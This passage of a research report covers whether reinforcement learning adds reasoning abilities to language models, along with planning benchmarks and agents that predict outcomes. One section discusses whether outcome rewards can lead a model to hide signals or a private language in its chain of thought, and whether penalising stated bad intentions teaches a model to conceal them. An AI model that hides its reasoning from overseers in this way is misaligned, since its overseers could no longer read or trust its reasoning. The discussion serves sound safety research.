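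The researchers tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts. In a separate experiment that followed one model through its training, the share of training problems it solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

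Lucky guesses could explain such a result in mathematics, where a wrong argument may end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set of school problems, the base model solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them it wrote at least one correct argument. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

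They also measured how natural the trained model's solutions looked to the base model, using perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

T is the number of tokens in the solution, x is the problem and yₜ is the t-th token. Perplexity is 1 if the base model assigns every token a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, so Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already have written them.

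This is weaker evidence than the counts of solved problems. It comes from two AIME problems with 16 answers from each of the two models, and perplexity is an average, so it can be low even when a few crucial tokens are very unlikely. If the base model gives 990 tokens in a solution a probability of 100% and each of the other ten a probability of 1%, the perplexity is only about 1.05, but the chance of writing that exact solution is 1 in 10²⁰.

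### How a model can get better and worse at once

Two problems are enough to show how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. A base model solves a geometry problem in 2% of attempts and a counting problem in 0.5%. After training, it solves the geometry problem 60% of the time and the counting problem never. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

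pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry, 1 attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Counting, 1 attempt | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average, 1 attempt | 1.25% | 30% |
| Geometry, 256 attempts | 99.4% | 100% |
| Counting, 256 attempts | 72.3% | 0% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 86% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model is 24 times as accurate as the base model. The two perform equally well at about 64 attempts, and the base model does better with more.

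GRPO could easily produce this result. When the base model generates eight answers to each problem, it has about a 15% chance of solving the geometry problem at least once and about a 4% chance of solving the counting problem. GRPO therefore rewards geometry sooner and more often, and habits that help with geometry, such as always setting up coordinates, may replace the unusual approach that sometimes worked for counting. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-problem example to explain the results of Yue and colleagues. It describes training as pushing success rates on some problems towards 100% and lowering others.

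### Habits and knowledge from pretraining

Pretraining data contains millions of worked solutions, some of which show people checking their work and changing their minds, so a base model can learn to do this too. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies by Gandhi and colleagues and others that found checking and backtracking in base models. It also cites Venhoff and colleagues, who concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such behaviours. Yue and colleagues found long, reflective solutions among 2,048 attempts by a base model at the hardest AIME problems.

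Another way to isolate the contribution of pretraining is to train models with random rewards. In 2025, Shao and colleagues used rewards unrelated to whether the models' answers were right, and some Qwen models still improved at mathematics. Such rewards can't teach a model which methods work, so the training must have made the models more often use something they already knew. The effect was much weaker in other model families, so it is better evidence about Qwen's pretraining than about reinforcement learning in general. Much of the research in this area relies on Qwen models, and an improvement in one of them doesn't by itself show that it learned from the reward.

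### Can reinforcement learning add abilities?

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) disputed the findings of Yue and colleagues, arguing that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if training continues long enough. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports on similar prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Several measures kept the training stable, such as periodically resetting the reference model, an earlier version that limits how far the new one can drift. These gains are large, but average scores can't show whether the model could have solved the same puzzles before this training if given enough attempts.

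Wang and colleagues suggest how making old skills more reliable can produce new ones. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 70% gives 0.7⁵, or 17%. Small improvements accumulate across steps, just as errors do in LeCun's argument. The effect is larger for problems with more steps. With ten steps, the same improvement would raise the success rate from about one in 170,000 attempts to one in 35.

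The test used four unfamiliar algebraic systems, one of them based on a Rubik's cube. Models trained only on single operations were tested on problems with two to five. Success on these longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the individual steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. After training, the models could solve problems they had almost never solved before, although some individual skills got worse. Training never rewarded long solutions, so reinforcement learning had not simply picked out ones that the base model already wrote.

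The case that training adds new abilities might be stronger for agents, because an agent can use what it finds out. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", it has to look up the director and then search for the nationality. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with a search tool on 200 questions, about half of them of this kind. With 64 attempts at each of 100 new ones, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81.

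Zhai and colleagues' data gives little support to their conclusion that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks with dependent steps. On these tasks, the model solved five questions after training that it hadn't solved before, and failed one that it had. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. The model also gained five questions and lost one among those that needed two independent searches, so the benefit wasn't specific to dependent steps. Their analysis of the trained agent found that it had improved mostly at using the information it retrieved, and less at deciding what to search for. That improvement is useful, but it doesn't clearly show that the agent got better at predicting the consequences of its actions.

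### More computing per question

OpenAI's results for o1 separate the effect of test-time compute from that of training fairly well. The model scored 74% on AIME with one answer per problem and 83% when it voted among 64. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so the gain came only from the extra sampling and voting. Using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised the score to 93%. For GPT-4o, voting among 64 answers added only four points. Extra attempts help most when the model already tends to produce the right answer, or when there is another way to identify it.

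OpenAI entered a version of o1 with further training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose the submissions, and would have averaged 156 with random choices. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, enough for a gold medal.

Reinforcement learning does more than make a base model's most probable answers more frequent, at least in a Qwen model with four billion parameters and answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base model with a method that favours answers to which it already gives a high overall probability. The method raises that probability to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, this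 improved the model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On AIME, the method did no better than always writing the most probable next token.

### Learning from another model's reasoning

A developer can also train a model to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one, which is called **distillation**. This shows the model correct solutions that it might never have found itself. Yue and colleagues compared a base model with two versions of it, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version scored well above the base model however many attempts they allowed. They conclude that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning does not.

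Cai and colleagues combined the two methods. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts and showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The idea is plausible because a few examples could be enough to produce the first successes that GRPO needs.

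But their starting scores were suspiciously low. They report that Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems with 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 68.3% for the base version of the same model on AIME problems from four years. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing whatever held the models back in this set-up, such as the format of their answers.

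Imitation can also narrow a model's abilities. After Zhai and colleagues trained their base model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, it solved 73 of the 100 film-type questions, down from 77. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model couldn't, and failed on only one that the imitation-trained model solved. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so it is better evidence than their comparison with the base model.

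### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang and colleagues provide the most informative evidence from 2026, because they combined a base model with its trained version inside a single answer. The base model wrote the text except where the two models' top choices for the next token differed. At those positions, about 4% of the total, a program used the trained model's token. On 120 AIME problems, the base model's accuracy was 10.0% and the trained model's was 19.3%. The combination reached 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the trained model's improvement.

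This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the procedure corrects every disagreement between the two models. If both always wrote their preferred token, it would reproduce the trained model's answers exactly. The experiment does show that the models disagree on few tokens and that those tokens have a large effect on the rest of the answer. With the borrowed tokens, the base model wrote answers almost twice as long.

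Some of the effect came from the trained model's first word, which was nearly always "Alright". Making the base model begin the same way raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. Most of the rest came from later choices, which the researchers couldn't replace with a simple rule. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" at places that seemed suitable, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model seemed to have learned when to stop and check.

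They then gave each system 256 attempts.

| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found, but did not clearly overtake it. The combination beat the trained model by a margin that chance would not easily explain, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Mixing whole answers from the two models, in proportions that gave the same accuracy with one attempt, brought no such gain. So a trained model can learn useful decisions while losing variety, and its score at 256 attempts doesn't fully measure what it has learned.

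The catch-up result seems to hold for ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, but it no longer justifies concluding that the training adds nothing. The dispute remains unsettled, partly because the experiments use small models and modest amounts of training. OpenAI hasn't published the same comparison for o1 or its successors, and the gap between base and trained models could be quite different for those models.

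### When a rare success becomes routine

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues say a model can solve a problem if it succeeds at least once in a few hundred attempts. By that standard, a model whose success rate on the geometry problem rises from 2% to 60% has become more reliable at something it could already do. Wang and colleagues require a success rate of at least 12.5% and treat anything below about 2.3% as inability, so they would call the same change a new ability.

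Under the more generous definition, every model can do everything given enough attempts, because even a program that types random tokens will eventually write any proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts. That is fair, but it makes the boundary depend on how much computing power is available. An experiment also cannot establish that a model never solves a problem, since even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 1%.

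The practical value of a rare success depends on whether something can identify it. If a program can test every answer, a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is useful, and reinforcement learning mainly saves computation. But an agent working on a live database usually gets one attempt, so raising its success rate from 2% to 60% changes which tasks people can give it, whether or not the improvement counts as a new ability. Similarly, a base model that occasionally works out what a command will delete has some knowledge of the command's effects, but this knowledge protects the database only if the agent uses it every time.

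### Does rewarding outcomes make reasoning harder to read?

Soon after o1's release, some AI safety researchers argued that this kind of training was a step in the wrong direction. An ordinary language model has mostly learned to write as people do, so if its answers improve when a user asks it to reason step by step, the likely reason is that the reasoning makes sense. But outcome rewards reinforce any text that leads to right answers, including text that might work for reasons a reader can't see. A model could learn phrases that steer its own later computation, or gradually develop a private language.

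The argument applies to models' goals as well as their writing. Imitating people gives a model a rough version of many human concepts that nobody knows how to define. For example, when asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, it doesn't suggest killing everyone who could get it. Training on a score pushes a model toward whatever scores well, so its designers have to specify what they want more exactly.

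Some researchers think that models that reason in text may be safer than the alternatives because people can read the text, provided that it remains faithful to the model's actual reasoning. A developer could have another model paraphrase each step before the reasoning continues. This would destroy signals hidden in the wording, but only if the paraphraser varied the wording enough and wasn't influenced by the same signals itself. Rewarding steps for being readable is less promising, because readable text can still contain patterns that readers miss. Punishing a model for writing down bad intentions may only teach it to express them differently, which is also why OpenAI said it would not train o1's chain of thought to follow its policies.

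Others doubt that the language will drift very far, because reinforcement learning starts from a model that already reasons in human language, and learning new habits is slower than using old ones. In mathematics, a new notation might stay intelligible because the results have to pass an independent check. Those who expect more drift reply that human mathematicians have invented theories that almost nobody else can follow, and that each small step away from ordinary language may help the model.

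The experiments of Zhang and colleagues offer some support to both sides. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the trained model's changes were ordinary substitutions of one word or phrase for another, so the text remained readable. Yet "Alright" raised accuracy by about three points, although it contains no information about the problem. This is a harmless example of the critics' concern that a word can help for reasons other than its meaning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a paper from April 2026, makes the more general objection that a model can earn the reward without writing reasoning that another model could follow to the same answer, or reasoning on which its own answer depends.

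## Tests of planning in reasoning models

Rewarding a model for right answers may not teach it to plan, so researchers also test planning directly. They give the model a starting position, a goal and usually the rules, and a program checks whether the model's moves reach the goal. Scores on these tests have risen rapidly since o1, but they are hard to interpret because a model can find a correct plan without comparing the outcomes of different moves.

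### What a planning test has to control for

The solution to a test problem may be in a model's training data. Randomly generating new problems reduces this risk, but they can still closely resemble old ones, so researchers also rename the objects and actions. A program that plans from the rules does equally well whatever names are used. If a model does much worse after the renaming, it was probably relying on familiar words.

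Tests on short plans can make a model look more reliable than it is, because small error rates compound over many moves. A model that gets 99% of its moves right completes a 4-move plan in 96% of attempts but a 200-move plan in only 13%.

A plan is **valid** if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal, and **optimal** if no valid plan is shorter. Some puzzles have a simple rule that always gives a valid plan but not always an optimal one. In a blocks puzzle, the solver can put every block that isn't yet in its final place on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. This works without looking ahead, and the plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one, because each misplaced block has to move at least once and the rule moves it at most twice. Suppose A is on B, C is next to them, and the goal is to have A on C. The rule moves A to the table and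 then onto C, which takes two moves, but A could go directly onto C in one. A test that accepts any valid plan can't distinguish a model that follows this rule from one that searches.

Finally, a test may state the rules or leave the model to discover them by trying actions and seeing what they do. Stating the rules gives the model the transition function, which it then only has to apply.

### PlanBench and its disguised version

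*PlanBench* (2022) is a set of planning tests from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. Its best-known part, Blocksworld, has 600 problems with three to five blocks. The prompt explains the rules in English. The solutions take 2 to 16 steps, where picking up a block and putting it down count as two steps.

Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems as Blocksworld, but its actions and relations have different names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "stack" becomes "overcome", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. These names are misleading as well as unfamiliar, so the group also made a version that uses random strings of letters instead.

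*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that two early models, GPT-3 and BLOOM, performed poorly even on undisguised problems, most of which needed eight steps or fewer. In a preliminary test, people found the optimal plan 70% of the time.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) compared the next generation of language models with o1, a week after o1's release. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems, and the best of these language models, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved about 63%. None of them solved more than 5% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), reports that o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings. Earlier models had solved none of the random-string problems.

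The group also tested o1-preview on 110 harder problems, with up to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, and it solved only about 24%. Plan length alone doesn't explain the low score. If 97.8% was the model's success rate on 8-step plans and its error rate per step was constant, it should have completed about 92% of 30-step plans. Each step was probably harder in the larger problems, because there were more moves to choose from and more blocks to keep track of. When the group changed some problems so that they had no solution, o1-preview correctly identified 27% of them as unsolvable and gave an impossible plan for 54%.

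### o1's plans in six other tests

In *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined how o1's plans failed. They gave three models ten problems in each of six tasks and checked whether the plans were feasible and optimal. They also tested whether the models could still plan when arbitrary symbols replaced the names of the actions. The table shows how many feasible plans each model produced.

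| Task | GPT-4 | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Carrying balls between rooms | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Changing tyres | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Building with robots | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the failures came from breaking the rules rather than misunderstanding the goal. In the cocktail task, a robot may fill a glass only if it is empty, but o1-mini filled one that already held an ingredient. This is a simple kind of prediction failure, because the model did not account for the effect of its own earlier step. On the floor-painting task, o1-preview broke the rules in three problems and GPT-4 in nine. In the other seven problems, o1-preview's moves were legal but never reached the goal.

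Feasible plans were often longer than necessary. GPT-4 solved 70% of problems that involved carrying balls between rooms but found the shortest plan for only 20%. For o1-preview, the figures were 90% and 70%. In its one failure, both balls were already in the right room, so the correct plan was to do nothing, but the model treated the other room as the goal and moved them.

The renamed versions were much harder. GPT-4 solved none of them, and o1-preview solved some but did clearly worse than on the originals. With only ten problems per task, these results are rough. A model that solves 74% of tyre problems in the long run would still get all ten right about 5% of the time.

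### Kambhampati's interpretation

Kambhampati describes what ordinary language models do as approximate retrieval. On this view, a model that seems to plan is combining pieces of plans from its training text, without checking whether each action is possible at that point. His best evidence is that models do worse when the familiar words in a problem are replaced, since a system that applied the rules wouldn't need those words.

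He treats o1 as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and his group accepted that it was a substantial advance. But they pointed out that o1 did not guarantee a correct plan, while ordinary planning software solves these problems in a fraction of a second.

In his proposal, called LLM-Modulo, the language model suggests plans and other programs check them. A verifier applies the rules to each action in turn and reports the first one that isn't possible. The model then revises the plan, and the process repeats until the plan passes or the attempts run out. In early tests with up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems, but only 10% of the Mystery version.

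In this arrangement, the system as a whole predicts explicitly, but it uses rules that a programmer wrote to do so, as AlphaZero does. The arrangement therefore works only where people can write the rules down.

The renaming argument is good evidence about GPT-4, which lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, but it is weaker for o1. A person would also make more mistakes if "attack" meant picking up a block, because they would have to keep track of what each word meant. And o1-preview still solved 37% of the problems when the words were random strings, which is hard to explain as retrieval of familiar plans, at least if retrieval means matching words.

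### Newer models on the same problems

The 2024 scores are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested later models on four PlanBench tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld. Google's Gemini-3-flash solved an average of 97% of the problems without outside help.

The same researchers tried a method related to Kambhampati's, in which a language model translates the problem into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and planning software then solves it. With this method, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four tasks and more than 90% in the fourth, but it did much worse alone. GPT-5-mini improved from 76.6% to 91.6%, while Gemini-3-flash's score changed by only 0.1 percentage points. So an external planner still helps some models a great deal, but not all language models need one.

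*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports a harder test. It compared language models with programs such as LAMA, a well-known classical planner, on problems from a 2023 competition for planning software. The best language models were competitive with these programs, and several of their valid plans had more than 200 steps. An older model, GPT-4.1, solved 20 of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones.

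Gemini 3.1 Pro did well even when random symbols replaced every name in the problems, but its reasoning showed that it often worked out which puzzle it had been given. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the way things moved on a grid. This weakens renaming as a control for memory, because a model that recognises Sokoban can use what it has learned about the game. However, it didn't recognise four kinds of problem, and its scores on those fell only slightly from the ordinary version. It solved four fewer problems of one kind and one fewer of each of the other three. It also wrote much more reasoning for the renamed problems. Both results suggest that it was slowly applying the rules it had been given instead of recalling plans.

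### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle is big enough. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was a version of Blocksworld. In another, the solver swaps two rows of checkers, and in a third, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. The fourth was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

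Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better on medium-sized puzzles than similar models that answered without long reasoning, but no better on the smallest ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model failed almost every time. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

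Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude Opus partly as a joke. Two of his objections are serious. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, and the Apple researchers had counted these as failures. The models also had a limit on how much they could write. The shortest solution for N discs has

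2ᴺ − 1

moves, or 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the list for 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens, several times what the models were allowed. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution instead, the models could write it.

The token limit doesn't explain all the failures. Listing the moves for 10 discs takes only about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 available, although a model that also wrote down the position after every move would need several times as many. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests with these objections in mind. When they used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, the model easily solved it, including some versions with more than 100 pairs. But it still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when it could work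 in stages.

The remaining finding is about carrying out long procedures. The Tower of Hanoi needs very little planning because a fixed rule solves it. Every other move shifts the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve that disc. A solver that knows this rule only has to keep track of the discs and avoid mistakes. If it gets 99.9% of moves right, it finishes 8 discs in 77% of attempts, 10 discs in 36%, and 15 discs practically never. A small error rate would therefore produce a sudden collapse as puzzles grow. The collapse shows that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably track a state through hundreds of changes in text, but not that their reasoning was an illusion. The later comparison with planning software included valid plans of more than 200 steps, about as long as the solution for eight discs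 (255 moves), so this limit has also risen.

### A forecast from the time of o1

After o1's release, one AI safety researcher reviewed results like these to judge whether language models could do model-based planning. The researcher defined such planning as a way of processing information, which others could in principle look for inside a trained network, so a high score would not be enough to meet the definition. In this report's terms, the model would have to hold a state, predict how candidate actions change it, and choose an action by comparing the predicted results.

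The researcher concluded that models up to GPT-4 probably couldn't do this for more than a trivial number of steps, even with very simple states, and that reasoning models up to o1 probably couldn't either with relatively simple states. The researcher expected the bottleneck to be the complexity of the states, particularly whether a model could write them down in a few tokens, and predicted that larger models of the same general kind could plausibly plan, but inefficiently, because they might have to write out each intermediate state.

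This forecast has held up fairly well. The verdict on o1 fits its 24% on the harder block problems, though it applied to particular models that later ones have overtaken. The expectation that planning would be possible but wordy fits Gemini 3.1 Pro's extra reasoning on disguised problems. Nearly all the successes so far are in puzzles whose states are easy to write down, so they don't test the suspected bottleneck. It is still an open question whether important real-world work requires efficient planning over complicated states.

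### ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules by acting

PlanBench and the Apple puzzles include descriptions of what the actions do, but ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not. In each game, the model sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out what the squares represent, what the actions change and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one of the abilities the benchmark tests is using observations to build a model of the game that can predict future states. People given no instructions have solved every game.

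The scoring punishes trial and error. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a level is

min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

where the human figure is that of the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Reasoning is free, because only actions that change the game count. An agent that can work out the effect of a move in text before trying it therefore has a large advantage.

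The first reports put the best model at 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize later revised its paper to give a score of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, up from 0.43% for GPT-5.5. The newest scores are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a short news report from December. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November, along with users' complaints about its mistakes.

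| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March (revised in April) | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

Some of this progress may come from practice on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them from the effects of its actions. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did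 worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These results don't show that Anthropic trained on the ARC-AGI-3 games themselves, and the company hasn't explained the improvement.

### Why the harness matters

GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September came from the same model run with different harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider's harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compresses the conversation when it gets too long.

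This makes a big difference when the rules are unknown. Suppose the model works out on its twelfth move that stepping on a red square opens a door. If it keeps its reasoning, it still has this discovery on the thirteenth move. Otherwise it has only what it wrote in its notes, and if it left out something that seemed unimportant, such as which door opened, it has to use extra actions to find out again. The standard score therefore depends on how well the model takes notes as well as on how well it learns and plans. Astra's standard score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% when it reasoned more at each move, while its score with the provider's settings was above 98% at both levels of effort. Longer thinking may have partly made up for what the model had forgotten.

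Constantin (2026) is only half right to attribute Astra's 99.9% to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already tried similar settings with GPT-5.6 Sol in July and got 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. If memory were all that mattered, Sol should have come much closer to Astra. OpenAI describes the effect as a tripling in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), while The Decoder compares the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, a fivefold increase. The tripling better matches the rise from Sol's 13.3% on the public games, so the 7.8% probably comes from a different set of games.

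François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not a harness that is designed for these games or contains knowledge about them. Such a harness can produce a high score even if the model lacks general ability. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a more general harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes the language model write the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan before acting. If the program predicts that a block will stop at a wall and the block goes through, the model has to correct the program. This is as clear a case of explicit prediction as MuZero. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the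 system scored 99% on the public games, whereas Opus 4.8 by itself had scored about 1.5% in the official test. However, the researchers reported the 99% score themselves, and ARC Prize hasn't verified it. They also used a stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The harness also supplies memory and repeated checks, so the gain doesn't show how much prediction alone contributes.

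### From a high score to explicit prediction

A valid 200-step plan is evidence that a model can keep track of what its moves do, because it gets no feedback along the way and one impossible move makes the plan invalid. But a model can solve block-stacking problems and the Tower of Hanoi by following a fixed rule, so a valid plan for these is not evidence that it compared alternatives. Optimal plans for large, unfamiliar problems are better evidence of comparison, since nobody knows a simple rule that finds them, but most of these tests only require valid plans.

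The ARC-AGI-3 results are stronger evidence about prediction, because the model has to learn the effects of its actions without trying everything. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. Under the definitions used here, those rules are a world model in text. A language model can therefore acquire and use a world model without a separately designed predictor, at least in games with a small grid and clear rules.

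They don't show that every good move came from such a prediction. Astra could have recognised a familiar type of game and played it out of habit, then written rules that happened to be correct. The standard harness makes this fairly easy to check, because researchers can read and edit the model's notes. For example, they could reverse a note that red squares open doors and see whether Astra still steps on them. With the provider's settings, where the model plays almost perfectly, much of what it has learned may be in the preserved reasoning, which outside researchers can't read or change.

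Games also leave out actions that do lasting harm. A bad move on the grid loses only a few points, so a high score doesn't show that a model would recognise a command it should never try.

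## Language-model agents that predict outcomes before acting

Researchers can test how much explicit prediction helps an agent by comparing the same agent with and without it. This is more direct than looking at a high game score, which doesn't show how much prediction contributed. To add prediction, researchers have tried giving agents a simulator to consult, training them to predict how their environment will respond, and rewarding them for accurate predictions written before they act.

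### Searching through imagined steps

An early example is RAP, short for Reasoning via Planning, which Hao and colleagues presented in 2023. RAP uses one language model in two roles. In a block puzzle, one prompt asks the model which moves are possible, and another asks how the blocks would stand after a given move. Ordinary code keeps the answers in a tree and decides which branch to extend. From a state s, it picks the action a with the highest value of

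Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) summarises the rewards found so far after taking action a in state s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the state, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action there, and w sets how strongly it favours less-tried actions. Suppose w = 1 and the search has visited a state ten times. An action with Q = 0.6 that it has tried eight times scores 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14. An action with Q = 0.4 that it has tried twice scores 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the search explores the second action next.

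Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023) searches over reasoning steps. The model proposes several ways to continue a solution and rates them, and code keeps the promising ones and backtracks when they fail. A step may be just a line of arithmetic, so the search doesn't have to predict how an action would affect the outside world.

WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, applied the idea to websites, where an agent can't always undo a click. The agent lists a few candidate clicks. For each one, a language model describes the page it would probably lead to and rates how much closer that page would bring the agent to its goal. The agent then makes the highest-rated click. This is close to LeCun's Mode-2, but it uses written descriptions instead of learned representations.

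The number of model calls grows quickly. With three candidate actions, the agent might need seven calls (one to list them, three to predict and three to rate), while an agent that clicks without predicting needs one. Looking two clicks ahead, with three options each time, takes 12 predictions (3 + 9). Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, mention this overhead and a second drawback, that a separate simulator may not match the policy it serves.

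### Agents that may consult a perfect simulator

In these systems, code determines when the model predicts. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let the agent choose. At each turn, it could either try an action in a simulator or carry it out in the environment. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, Sokoban, finding a place in a house, and moving objects with a robot arm. The researchers also ran the same models without telling them about the simulator. The table shows average success across the tasks for six of the nine models.

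| Model | Attempts in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Access to the simulator raised the average slightly for two of the nine models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for six. The models called the simulator even less when it was a video generator and the questions were about pictures. Five of the nine used it for fewer than 1% of these questions, and accuracy hardly changed for any of them.

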